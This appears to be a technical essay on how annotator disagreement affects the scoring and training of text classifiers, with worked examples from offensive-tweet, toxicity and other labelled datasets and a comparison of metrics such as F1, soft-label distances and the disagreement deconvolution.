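0.756 × .915 + 0.148 × .817 + 0.096 × .656 ≈ .88

Keeping only the unanimous tweets would have raised the score by about 4 points, to .915, even though the entries did 26 points worse on tweets where annotators split three to two. Dropping only those three-to-two tweets would have raised the score by about 2 points.

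This calculation is approximate because F1 depends on the total numbers of false alarms and misses, which don't combine in proportion to group size. For the sentiment tweets, for example, weighting the three scores by the number of tweets gives .682, while the F1 on all the tweets together is .669, a difference of about one point.

Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that the high scores at OffensEval were probably due in part to the large number of unanimous tweets, and they want future test sets to contain extra disputed ones. They are right about the cause, but if three-quarters of tweets really are unanimous, users of these classifiers should still expect a score of about .88. A test set with extra disputed tweets would understate performance on real tweets. The BERT classifier's F1 is about .73 when the three agreement levels are weighted equally, about .81 when they are weighted by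 their projected shares of the 400,000 tweets, and .86 on the unanimous tweets alone.

Extra disputed items are still useful because they make b more precise. With only 113 three-to-two tweets, the OffensEval figure of .656 has a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way, if we treat it as an accuracy. That adds less than one point of uncertainty to the overall score, since these tweets are under a tenth of the total. A builder who only wants an overall score can therefore manage with few disputed items, but needs several hundred to learn how the classifier handles them. With that many, the builder should weight each group by its natural share when calculating the overall score.

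The share of disputed items can affect the score more than the gap does. In Nakamura and colleagues' more reliable studies, the models scored 23 points lower on disputed texts than on undisputed ones, and two people disagreed on about 13% of texts. In the less reliable studies, the gap was only 16 points, but two people disagreed on about 25% of texts. By the formula, removing the disputed texts would raise the score by about 3 points in the first group and 4 in the second.

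A small effect is also easy to miss. In *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?*, Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen (2020) had two annotators decide whether each of 518 dictionary concepts is at the level people naturally use, such as "apple" rather than "fruit". They disagreed on 65. A classifier trained on the agreed concepts had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of .84 on agreed concepts, but an accuracy of only .62 on the disputed ones when scored against the first annotator. Yet the team found no statistically significant difference between training and testing on all the concepts and training and testing on only the agreed ones. The formula predicts a difference of about 3 points, which is hard to detect with 518 items, so this result isn't evidence that filtering is harmless.

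In an older image-recognition study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for a well-known benchmark and recorded what share of crowdworkers thought each image showed its supposed object. Existing classifiers scored about 12 points lower than on the original test set when the researchers picked new images to match its agreement levels, but about 2 points higher when they picked the images with the highest agreement for each object. All the new images came from the same pool, so the choice of cut-off changed accuracy by about 14 points.

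Some builders make a test harder by using an algorithm to remove the items that existing models find easy. This selects for disputed items, often unintentionally. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined one such algorithm, AFLite, on two datasets. The stronger the model used for filtering, the less annotators agreed on the remaining items. A low score on a test like this could mean that the items are difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled.

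### Do disputed items make a test unfair?

*From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) supports a serious argument for filtering test sets anyway. It proposes a model in which annotators label hard items as if by flipping a coin. If the model is right, no classifier can reliably predict those labels, so a test that includes hard items partly measures luck. A fair test would use only items on which annotators agree.

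Under this model too, annotators would agree on some hard items by chance. Two coin flips match half the time, so the 65 disagreements in Hollink and colleagues' data would imply about 65 more hard concepts among the 453 agreed ones, or 14% of them. Five coin flips all match only one time in 16, so the 286 OffensEval tweets without a unanimous vote would imply only about 19 more hard tweets among the 887 unanimous ones.

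Disputed labels carry some information. When Leonardelli and colleagues trained BERT only on tweets whose annotators had split three to two, it reached an F1 of .639, which fell to .505 when they replaced the labels with random ones.

A weaker version of the objection survives, which is that disputed labels are unstable. Imagine a text that 60% of people would call offensive, and a perfect classifier that always gives the more common view. The chance that at least three of five random annotators share that view is:

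10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

On texts like this, a perfect classifier would score 68%. The majority label from a second group of five people would match the first group's 57% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²).

The perfect classifier's score also depends on how the vote turned out. A three-to-two vote for the more common view has probability 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², and one against it has probability 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6². Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives 0.6, so the perfect classifier scores 60% on the texts that split three to two. The table repeats the calculation for other texts. The last row covers a collection in which the share of people holding the more common view is spread evenly between 50% and 100%.

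| Share of people with the more common view | All votes | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 88% | 77% | 60% |
| 70% | 84% | 99% | 93% | 70% |
| 80% | 94% | 99.9% | 98% | 80% |
| Spread evenly from 50% to 100% | 84% | 98% | 89% | 66% |

Even a perfect classifier would therefore score much lower on three-to-two votes. In the last row the drop is 32 points, more than the 26-point drop for the OffensEval entries. The comparison is rough because the entries' scores are F1 and nobody knows how opinion on those tweets is really spread. If 80% of people agreed on the label for most three-to-two tweets, a perfect classifier would get 80% of those tweets right, and the entries' .656 would leave a lot of room for improvement.

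When the OffensEval tweets were relabelled, the new majority label differed from the organisers' official label on 75 of the 1,173 tweets. Half of these were among the 113 tweets on which the new annotators split three to two. The two sets of human labels therefore disagreed on about a third of the three-to-two tweets, compared with about 3.5% of the rest. The competition entries had an F1 of .656 on the three-to-two tweets.

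We can make a similar comparison with people using Nakamura and colleagues' published agreement figures. We calculate that on clear texts, the third person matched the other two about 92% of the time in the more reliable studies and 81% in the less reliable ones. The models matched the third person 89% and 81% of the time. On disputed texts, the other two people gave opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, so exactly one of them matched the third person, an average of 50%. The models matched the third person 66% and 65% of the time. This part of the comparison favours the models because disputed texts are by definition the ones on which those two people disagreed. Even so, weaknesses in the models probably don't explain most of the drop on disputed texts.

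Researchers who reread a classifier's errors also find many that are debatable. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to classify sentences about abortion as arguing for it, arguing against it or making no argument. Their annotator reread the 442 sentences where the model's answer differed from the dataset's label. The annotator considered 205 of them borderline and relabelled 90 of these, 83 of them to match the model's answer. The annotator relabelled only 6 of the other 237 sentences.

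Counting the relabelled sentences in the model's favour would raise its accuracy from about 78% to 82%, but this is probably too generous. The annotator reviewed only sentences that the model had supposedly got wrong, so relabelling could raise the score but not lower it. A fair check would also relabel a sample of the model's "correct" answers, some of which might be wrong. Pietroń and colleagues acknowledge this and call the exercise a pilot. They still judged 355 of the 442 reviewed answers, or 80%, to be real mistakes by the model.

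*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026) describes a competition on judging whether stories are similar. The organisers looked at the items that most entries got wrong and found no obvious labelling errors among those they reread, only highly ambiguous cases.

The objection is right that the classifier is not the only cause of a low score on disputed items. Whether to remove those items depends on what the score will be used for.

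Unstable labels usually add only a little luck to a ranking of classifiers. Suppose two equally good classifiers give different answers on half of the 113 tweets with three-to-two votes, and coin flips decide which answer counts as correct. On average, one classifier will finish about six tweets ahead, or half a percentage point on the full set of 1,173. That lead could decide a close contest but couldn't explain a gap of five points, and a larger test set would reduce it.

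Disputed items have to stay in the test set if the score is meant to predict how a classifier will do in use, whoever is to blame for the errors. Many people will disagree with a moderator who acts on the classifier's output, and it doesn't help them that another human moderator would have faced the same complaints.

Filtering makes sense when the aim is to check whether a classifier has a particular ability, because a builder who wants to know why it fails on a certain kind of sentence needs to be sure that it did fail. *HateCheck* (2020) tests hate speech classifiers in this way, using short texts, many of them generated from templates. Five annotators checked each of the 3,901 cases, and on 22 of them fewer than four agreed with the intended label. The team removed these and every other case built from the same templates, 173 in all, to keep the number of examples of hate equal across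 the targeted groups. The 22 disputed cases were only 0.6% of the total and could have changed the overall accuracy by about half a point at most.

For most other tests, a builder can keep every item and publish a score for each agreement level, as Kenyon-Dean and colleagues recommend. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, a study of language models that judge software, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) hold out one person's label and measure how well the model matches it within each agreement level. They recommend publishing this alongside how well other people match that person. If people match each other 92% of the time on clear texts and the model matches them 75% of the time, ambiguity can't explain the gap. If both figures are near 60% on disputed texts, a better model may not help much, and the builder would do better to look at the labelling instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues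 rewrote the instructions for one of their least reliable tasks, agreement between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most of the recent models also agreed with people more closely.

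## Scoring a classifier against each annotator

Builders who keep the disputed items usually still compare the classifier with one majority label per item, even if they publish a score for each agreement level. If three of five annotators call a comment toxic, a classifier that flags it gets full credit, although the other two disagree.

Suppose a test set has 100 comments with five votes each. The annotators are unanimous on 60 of them, split 4–1 on 20 and split 3–2 on 20. A classifier mislabels 2 of the unanimous comments, 3 of the 4–1 comments and 6 of the 3–2 comments, so it matches the majority label 89% of the time. But it matches only 415 of the 500 individual votes, or 83%. Even a classifier that matched every majority label would match only 440 votes (88%), because the other 60 votes went against the majority.

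The majority label hides more disagreement in some datasets than in others. Based on the vote shares given earlier, a classifier that always gave each text's majority label would match about 91% of votes in Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues' projection for 400,000 tweets, but only about 78% in Kenyon-Dean and colleagues' sentiment data.

Some votes against the majority are mistakes, though, so counting them all as genuine disagreement would overstate how often the classifier fails to reflect annotators' views.

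### The disagreement deconvolution

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, propose a correction for this. They score a classifier against each annotator's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same text many times without remembering their earlier answers. Nobody can observe primary labels directly, but repeat answers show how often people depart from them. With two possible labels, the method works like this:

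1. **Estimate the flip rate, f.** This is the chance that a single answer differs from the annotator's primary label. Two answers from one person differ when exactly one of them is a flip, so if people contradict themselves on a share r of repeated questions, r = 2f(1 − f). Solving for f gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.
2. **Correct the vote split.** Let s be the share of people whose primary label is "toxic". The observed share of toxic votes, p, comes from those people when they don't flip and from everyone else when they do: p = (1 − f)s + f(1 − s). Therefore s = (p − f) / (1 − 2f). If this is below zero, s is set to zero.
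3. **Draw a new test set.** For each text, draw at least ten labels at random in the corrected proportions.
4. **Score the classifier** against the new labels with any ordinary measure, such as precision or ROC AUC.

Few people answer the same question often enough for their individual flip rates to be estimated. Gordon and colleagues therefore pool repeat answers from texts with similar vote splits and use one flip rate for each pool.

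They demonstrate the method on a dataset of 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Between four and ten annotators judged whether each comment was toxic, and the data include 100,696 repeat answers, where an annotator judged the same comment again. On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators had called toxic, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so the flip rate is (1 − √0.418) / 2, or about 0.176.

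If six of ten annotators called a comment toxic, the corrected share is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 0.65, which leaves 0.35 for "not toxic". A classifier that flags this comment is scored as agreeing with about 65% of the annotators instead of 60%.

Gordon and colleagues print other figures for the same comment: 54% toxic, 28% not toxic and 18% non-primary. These are the corrected shares after setting aside 18% for flips. When the team draws labels for the new test set, it discards any that fall in the 18%. The remaining labels split 54 to 28, which is the same as 65 to 35 apart from rounding. Texts with high flip rates therefore end up with fewer labels and count slightly less in the final score.

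### What happened to the Jigsaw scores

The paper's abstract describes performance on Jigsaw as "corrected from .95 to .73 ROC AUC". This is easy to misread, because the paper's introduction compares a real model's published score of .95 with the .73 of a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label. Gordon and colleagues also tested a real neural network, built to a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition.

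| Classifier | Scored against | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best published model | Majority labels | .95 | – | – |
| Always predicts the majority | Majority labels | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always predicts the majority | Corrected labels | .734 | .774 | .494 |
| Neural network they tested | Majority labels | .973 | .527 | .827 |
| Neural network they tested | Corrected labels | .726 | .514 | .499 |

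The neural network's precision hardly changed, but its recall fell from .827 to .499. The corrected labels include many "toxic" labels on comments that most people found harmless, and each one counts as a miss when the network doesn't classify the comment as toxic.

Gordon and colleagues treat .734 as the highest score any classifier could reach. Predicting the majority label gives the best possible accuracy but not the best possible ROC AUC, because yes-or-no predictions don't rank comments within the flagged and unflagged groups. For example, if three comments have ten corrected labels each, of which 0, 4 and 10 are toxic, a classifier that flags only the third comment has a ROC AUC of .86. A classifier that scores them 0, 0.4 and 1 makes the same decisions at a threshold of 0.5 but has a ROC AUC of .95.

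The neural network's .726 therefore doesn't show that it was almost as good as possible. Precision gives a better idea of how much it could have improved. Annotators would disagree with about 49% of its flags, compared with 23% of the flags from a classifier that always follows the majority.

The correction matters much less where people mostly agree. In one of the other datasets, annotators labeled which sense of a word a sentence uses, such as whether "java" means coffee or the programming language. A classifier that always predicts the majority would match 98.7% of the raw votes and 99.7% of the corrected labels, so an ordinary test set is fine for that task.

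### How far to trust the correction

To check the method, Gordon and colleagues found 2,662 cases in which a Jigsaw annotator had answered the same question at least three times. They took the person's most common answer as the primary label. They then built an ordinary test set with one random answer per person and corrected it without using those cases. The correction brought accuracy 27% closer to its value on the primary labels and ROC AUC 36% closer, so most of the error remained. The estimated flip rate of 11.2% was close to the observed rate of 10.1%, so the remaining error probably comes mostly from applying one rate to many different people and comments.

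Many datasets have no repeat answers. For these, Gordon and colleagues predict each annotator's votes from those of similar annotators and treat the prediction errors as flips. On Jigsaw, this gave an average flip rate of 16.3%, compared with 12.2% from repeat answers, and raised the majority predictor's ROC AUC from .734 to .806. The method also counts a consistent but unusual opinion as a flip, so collecting repeat answers is safer. The team suggests dividing texts into at least ten bands by vote split and collecting repeat answers for at least 100 texts in each.

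A limit calculated from only a few votes is too high. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic, a classifier can agree with at most that 60%, but the majority among five random annotators averages 70% of the votes. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) examines this bias for emotion labels and notes that earlier work on disagreement had not addressed it.

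Builders sometimes take the rate at which two people agree as the limit instead. *ToxiFrench* (2025) reports that two annotators agreed on 90% of a sample of French comments, and concludes that no toxicity classifier could do much better than 90% on the dataset. But agreement between two people is the lowest value the limit could have, and the limit is probably higher. If both annotators flip a coin on the same fifth of the comments and agree on the rest, the limit is 90%. If they instead each make independent mistakes on 5.3% of comments, they still agree with each other 90% of the time, but a perfect classifier agrees with each of them 94.7% of the time.

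### Distance from the soft label

Many researchers skip the single decision and compare the classifier's probabilities with the whole vote split. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) gives the formulas for two common measures. If q is the share of votes for a label and y is the probability the classifier gives it, then for each text:

Manhattan distance = sum over labels of |y − q|

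soft Brier score = sum over labels of (y − q)²

Manhattan distance and the soft Brier score are both averaged over all texts, and lower is better. For the comment with six toxic votes out of ten, a classifier that gives "toxic" a probability of 0.9 has a Manhattan distance of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and a soft Brier score of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. A classifier that gives "toxic" a probability of 0.6 scores zero on both.

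An older measure is cross-entropy, the sum over labels of −q × log y, where q is the share of annotators who chose a label and y is the probability the classifier gave it. Lower scores are better, but a perfect prediction scores zero only when the annotators are unanimous. On the 60–40 comment it scores 0.67, so even perfect predictions get worse scores on datasets with more disagreement. Cross-entropy can also score equally large errors differently. Predictions of 0.9 and 0.3 for the majority label are both 0.3 away from the votes, but the first scores 0.98 and the second 0.87, even though only the first favors the majority label.

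Manhattan distance can also mislead when there are few votes, because it can favor a classifier that exaggerates agreement. Suppose 90% of people would call a comment toxic and five of them vote. A classifier that correctly predicts 0.9 has an expected distance of 0.24 from those votes, while one that predicts 1.0 has an expected distance of 0.20. The soft Brier score ranks them correctly, at 0.036 for the first and 0.056 for the second, so it is the better choice when there are only a handful of annotators.

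Researchers have been moving towards such distances. Learning with Disagreements is a series of public competitions for software that predicts annotators' votes. The organisers of the 2023 round, described in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), ranked entries by cross-entropy and also published F1 scores, which gave a fairly similar ranking. For the next round, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) replaced both measures with Manhattan distance for categories and Wasserstein distance for rating scales. Wasserstein distance reflects how far a prediction is from the votes along the scale, so predicting 5 when people chose 6 is penalised less than predicting 1.

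Teams in the 2025 round could also predict the label each individual annotator gave. With two labels, the score is simply the share of those individual labels that the system got wrong:

error rate = (1 / number of annotators) × sum of |actual label − predicted label|

Individual annotators' labels were hard to predict. On a dataset about irony in nine languages, the best entry got 28.9% of them wrong. Always predicting the most common label got 31.6% wrong, and no other entry was significantly better than that. Entries did somewhat better at predicting how annotators split between the labels. The best entry had a Manhattan distance of 0.422, so its predicted share of "ironic" votes was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for predicting the same split every time.

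Entries did much better on natural language inference, where the best one got 12.4% of individual labels wrong and the simple baseline 34.5%. But the leading systems there used the annotators' written explanations, which new text doesn't come with. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test how well these systems predict the labels of new annotators.

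### Expected true and false positives

A builder can also keep precision, recall and F1 and let each text count partly as positive and partly as negative. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, did this for classifiers that look for hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. If k of a comment's N annotators called it hostile, its soft label is:

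q = (k + 1) / (N + 2)

Each flagged comment adds q to the expected true positives and 1 − q to the expected false positives. Each unflagged comment adds q to the expected false negatives and 1 − q to the expected true negatives. If two of three annotators called a comment hostile, q is 0.6, so flagging it counts as 0.6 of a true positive and 0.4 of a false positive.

The added 1 and 2 keep a few unanimous votes from being treated as certainty, but they greatly affect the score. A comment that all three annotators called hostile gets a q of only 0.8, so even a correct flag counts as a fifth of a false alarm. With about 22% of the comments in this test set hostile, a perfect classifier would have a macro F1 of only about .75 even if three annotators had agreed on every comment. One real classifier scored .726 against majority labels and .600 against these soft labels, and much of that drop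 comes from the formula.

Hakimi and colleagues also calculated soft labels with the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each annotator's error rates and assumes every comment has one true label. With these labels, the same classifier scored .714. Dawid–Skene treats most disagreement as error, so its soft labels stay close to the majority labels.

The team mainly compared classifiers trained on people's labels with classifiers trained on a larger number of labels from GPT-5.2. The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2 labels scored higher for three of the four underlying language models, whichever scoring method the team used. The team reports that soft labels (smoothed votes) reproduced the ranking from majority labels, but this isn't true of every close result. Soft labels are unlikely to reverse a large difference in scores, but they can easily reorder classifiers that are nearly tied. With the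 fourth language model, human labels ranked first of five training sets on majority labels, by .001, but fourth on soft labels.

Expected counts also simplify the disagreement deconvolution, because a builder can use the corrected share, such as 0.65 for the Jigsaw comment, as q instead of drawing random labels.

### Costs weighted by agreement

Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, keep the majority label but make mistakes on disputed texts cheaper. The cost of getting a text wrong depends on its votes:

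cost = |log((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))|

normalized excess cost = total cost of the texts the classifier got wrong / total cost of all texts

The penalty for a mistake is log 11, or 2.40, on a comment with a 10–0 vote and log(7/5), or 0.34, on one with a 6–4 vote, so the first mistake counts about seven times as much.

On the Jigsaw data, a simple word-counting classifier got 5.3% of comments wrong but had a normalized excess cost of only 1.8%, so its mistakes were mostly on comments that people disputed. The exact figure depends on the cost formula, and a reasonable alternative based on entropy gave 0.86%. Across the datasets tested, normalized excess cost ranked classifiers almost exactly as the plain error rate did, with a rank correlation of .95 to .98, so it is more useful for judging how serious a classifier's mistakes are than for choosing between classifiers.

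The deconvolution made Jigsaw classifiers look much worse, and this score makes them look better. Both results are correct because the two methods treat unavoidable disagreement differently. In the example of 100 comments, 12% of votes go against the majority, and no classifier could agree with those voters without disagreeing with others. The classifier's 11 mistakes add 5 percentage points, for a total of 17%. The deconvolution counts the 12 points against a classifier, except for any that come from annotators' slips, while Kang and Mussmann's score leaves them out. By their formula, the example's normalized excess cost is about 6%.

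### When the system must make one decision

A moderation system either removes a comment or leaves it up, so the most important score is the share of people who would agree with its decision. A builder should therefore calculate precision and recall against the corrected labels, at the threshold the system will use, and report them beside the scores of a classifier that always follows the majority. In the example, the maximum agreement is 88%, so 83% is better than it sounds.

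Distance from the soft label can't replace scoring against each annotator. Suppose 60% of people find a comment toxic, and the classifier removes comments it scores above 0.5. A score of 0.49 is close to the votes but leaves the comment up, against the wishes of most people. A score of 0.95 is much further from the votes but removes the comment, as most people want. Even a classifier that predicts exactly 0.6 removes the comment, and 40% of people will disagree with that decision. Soft-label distance is a good measure when someone will use the probability itself, for example to decide which comments a person should check.

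The choice of score can also change which classifier ranks best. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), classifiers trained on single labels had the best F1, while those trained on soft labels came closer to the annotators' votes. In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), Pastor and Oostdijk trained classifiers to find tweets that leave part of an argument unstated. F1 stayed at around .67 whatever they tried, but a model designed to predict the number of votes matched the split in annotators' votes better without lowering F1. That improvement would make little difference to a system that only flags tweets.

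### Whose agreement the score measures

All these scores measure agreement with the annotators, who may not resemble the people the classifier affects. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites a study of Civil Comments, the source of Jigsaw's data, in which African American and LGBTQ annotators rated comments as more toxic than a control group did. Suppose 80% of people in a targeted group find a comment toxic, and 40% of everyone else does. If a tenth of the annotators belong to the group, 44% of votes will be "toxic" and leaving the comment up will score best. On a forum where half the readers belong to the group, 60% of them all would find it toxic.

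Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that giving every annotator one vote puts minorities at a disadvantage. Weighting error penalties by agreement can make this worse, because misclassifying a comment that offends only a minority then carries a small penalty. Kang and Mussmann recommend checking whether low agreement is concentrated on texts about particular groups. The builder can also recruit annotators who resemble the classifier's users, or weight the votes to match those users.

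Annotators can also disagree with a label without objecting to the resulting decision. Someone who calls a comment toxic may not mind if it stays up, and Gordon and colleagues note that their method gives no credit for a label the annotator would have accepted as second best. When the annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic language in context, reviewed their disagreements, they used one category for cases in which the other answers were also correct. Having annotators label the same comments twice doesn't reliably reveal this indifference. The main annotator for *ToxiFrench* gave the same label 97% to 98% of the time on a second pass, but marked nearly 10% of the comments "maybe". Corrected scores may therefore overstate how many people would be unhappy with a classifier. Asking annotators whether they would accept each decision would measure this directly.

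A platform with a written policy may not want to follow popular opinion. For *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions* (2020), two researchers each read 1,000 texts and then wrote rules for what counts as toxic. Working separately with those rules, they agreed on 91% of 6,533 code-review comments and 90% of 4,140 chat messages. Hakimi and colleagues replaced one broad question with two narrower ones. They asked whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays immigrants negatively. Agreement rose from .175 in a pilot to between .43 and .49, where 0 means chance-level agreement, although they used different statistics before and after the change.

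Rules don't eliminate disagreement. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which the moderators of a Reddit forum disagreed on 29% of removed posts. Discussion can help, and in *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), agreement rose to .63 after annotators discussed the disputed sentences. But users won't have taken part in that discussion and may still disagree.

If a classifier is meant to apply a policy, the builder should score it against the separate labels of several people trained in that policy. A crowd's majority vote is a poor substitute on disputed text. An expert who relabelled 120 of the TikTok comments using the same two questions agreed with the crowd's majority on 96% of the comments where the crowd was unanimous, but on only 72% of those where it was split.

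## Whether to remove disputed items from the training set

The best way to compare a classifier trained with disputed items to one trained without them is to test both on the same unfiltered set and score each level of annotator agreement separately. This shows whether a gain on clear text comes with a loss on disputed text.

The sizes of the two training sets matter too. Suppose a builder has 10,000 labelled tweets, 3,000 of them disputed. Training one classifier on all 10,000 and another on the 7,000 clear tweets shows whether to discard the disputed labels, which the builder has already paid for. But if the classifier trained on the full set performs better, that may just be because it had more data. To find out whether disputed tweets are worse training material than clear ones, the builder should compare a classifier trained on the 7,000 clear tweets with one trained on 7,000 drawn at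 random from the full set.

Few published experiments do all of this, and many report differences of only one or two points. If two equally good classifiers give different answers on 100 of 1,000 test texts, chance alone can make one score two points higher than the other.

### Experiments that filter the test set as well

In *Five Psycholinguistic Characteristics for Better Interaction with Users*, Štajner, Yenikent and Franco-Salvador had three annotators label online posts for five yes-or-no qualities, such as whether a post is emotional. All three agreed on between 52% and 80% of posts, depending on the quality. The team trained some classifiers only on posts with full agreement and others on equally large random samples of all the posts, with majority labels. The classifiers trained on full agreement did significantly better. However, the test set also contained only posts with full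 agreement, so the comparison shows only that training on such posts helps in classifying others like them.

The team also tested its best emotion classifier on 1,000 newer tweets, half of them disputed. The classifier's macro F1 was 81%, compared with 95% on the clear test posts, and it fell to 74% on the tweets that at least two annotators called difficult. The paper gives no score on these tweets for a classifier trained on the mixed posts, which might have done better or worse.

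*More Than a Model* (2025) trains ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on the HateXplain posts. Weighted F1 was .817 when the training and test posts all had unanimous labels, and .689 when both sets included every post with a majority label. The paper attributes the drop to ambiguous training labels. To rule out an effect of size, it cuts the mixed dataset to 9,845 posts, the size of the unanimous one, and the score stays at about .69. But the two classifiers were still tested on different kinds of posts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training labels.

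The different test posts could explain nearly all of the drop. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a single BERT classifier on majority labels, and it scored 11 points higher on unanimous HateXplain posts than on all posts. The gap between the two ALBERT classifiers was 12.7 points. The measures differ slightly, so the remaining 1.7 points may not mean anything.

### Hard case bias

In *Learning with Annotation Noise*, Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009) worked out how disputed training items could cause a classifier to make mistakes on clear text. The hard case bias is the share of clear test items that the classifier gets wrong for this reason. They assumed the coin-flip model of hard items described earlier, in which some hard items get into the training data because annotators happened to agree on them.

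How much harm this does depends on the learning method. Coin-flip items do fairly little harm to a method that picks the boundary between classes with the fewest mistakes on the training data. If 100 of them lie close together, one label will typically outnumber the other by about 8. The method may move the boundary to suit the larger group, but only if this causes fewer than 8 mistakes on clear items. With 10,000 coin-flip items the typical surplus is about 80, a much smaller share of the items.

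The voted perceptron, an older method in common use at the time, is more vulnerable to disputed items. It goes through the items one at a time and shifts the boundary whenever it misclassifies one. Items far from the boundary can shift it a long way. In the worst case, a cluster of distant items with random labels repeatedly moves the boundary past clear items, which are then misclassified.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014) tested this on real labels in *Difficult Cases*. Twenty annotators read ten texts and decided whether each new word was related in meaning to an earlier one. An item counts as clear here if at most 2 or at least 17 annotators said it was related. It counts as disputed if the vote was closer but one side had at least 12 votes. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which the theory also predicts to be vulnerable. The table gives its average accuracy over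 25 random splits of the data.

| Training items | Accuracy on clear items | Accuracy on disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| Clear only | .781 | .643 |
| Clear and 100 disputed | .779 | .645 |
| Clear and all disputed | .764 | .654 |
| Clear, disputed and near-even splits with random labels | .761 | .650 |
| Disputed only | .620 | .626 |

Adding all the disputed items to the training set lowered the score on clear items by 1.7 points and raised it on disputed items by 1.1 points. Both differences are statistically significant. Weighted by the size of the two groups, the overall score is .725 for training on clear items only and .719 for training on the mixture. The mixed training set was about 70% larger, so a shortage of data can't explain its lower score on clear items.

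Beigman Klebanov and Beigman traced the loss to words that WordNet, a computerised dictionary, linked to earlier words but most annotators did not. The classifier used two measures of how closely words are related, one based on newspaper text and the other on WordNet. In one text, "deck" meant an observation deck, but WordNet linked it to "buy" because "deck" can also mean a packet of illegal drugs and "buy" can mean bribe. Training on cases like this reduced the weight the classifier gave to WordNet, so it missed clear pairs that only WordNet had caught, such as "wife" and "partner". On words clearly related to earlier ones, precision rose from 84% to 92%, but recall fell from 53% to 42%.

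The majority label on disputed items in this experiment averaged about 70% of the votes, so hard case bias doesn't require random labels. However, the classifier's two measures gave it no way to tell a false dictionary link from a real one. A modern language model has much more information about each text and might learn to handle both, so the size of the effect may be different for such a model.

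### Moderate and strict filters

Jamison and Gurevych (2015), in *Noise or additional information*, filtered the training data for five tasks but not the test data. They scored agreement on each item from −1 to 1 and tried a moderate and a strict cut-off. For the entailment task, the moderate cut-off removed about 29% of the sentence pairs and the strict one about three-quarters.

| Task | Items (disputed) | No filter | Moderate filter | Strict filter | Soft labels |
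|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in political blogs | 1,041 (161) | .236 | .231 | .140 | .223 |
| Checking word stems | 6,679 (822) | .797 | .796 | – | .766 |
| Textual entailment | 800 (230) | .513 | .543 | .499 | .499 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 14,439 (649) | .790 | .810 | .771 | .789 |
| Sadness in headlines | 100 (20) | .446 | .453 | .326 | .450 |

The scores for bias and sadness are correlations with the average human rating, and the others are F1 scores. Jamison and Gurevych report a significant benefit from moderate filtering in four of the five tasks, but for political bias the score rose only on disputed sentences (from .144 to .210) and fell slightly overall. They find the strongest gains on disputed items, the opposite of the 2014 experiment's result.

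The evidence for some of these gains is weak. The correlation for disputed headlines rose from .115 to .265, but with only 20 headlines the margin of error is roughly .4 either way. The team also chose some cut-offs by how well they worked on disputed development items. The results for entailment and parts of speech are more convincing, because they are based on more items and the classifiers trained on filtered data did better despite having less of it.

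Jamison and Gurevych found that strict filtering did worse than no filtering in all four tasks where they tried it. They attribute this to the small amount of data left.

### Equal numbers at each agreement level

Leonardelli and colleagues controlled the size and class balance of their training sets by taking 900 tweets at each agreement level, half offensive and half not, spread evenly over three topics. They fine-tuned BERT on every combination of levels and tested it on a similarly balanced set. In a second experiment they trained on two topics and tested on the third, which cut each training set by a third. They also repeated every run that included tweets labeled by a three-to-two vote, this time giving those tweets random labels.

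| Votes on training tweets | Number | F1 | F1 with random labels on 3–2 tweets | F1 on a new topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 900 | .746 | – | .719 |
| 4–1 | 900 | .734 | – | .677 |
| 3–2 | 900 | .639 | .505 | .567 |
| 5–0 and 4–1 | 1,800 | .755 | – | .732 |
| 5–0 and 3–2 | 1,800 | .723 | .684 | .714 |
| 4–1 and 3–2 | 1,800 | .728 | .657 | .659 |
| All | 2,700 | .745 | .719 | .722 |

Training on the 900 tweets that all five annotators labeled the same way worked as well as training on all 2,700. At equal size, tweets with a four-to-one split were nearly as good for training as unanimous ones, but tweets with a three-to-two split were much worse. The real labels on the three-to-two tweets worked better than random labels in every combination, but adding these tweets to the unanimous ones still lowered the score by 2.3 points.

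One likely reason is that three-to-two labels are so unstable. A classifier trained on majority labels gives them the same weight as unanimous ones.

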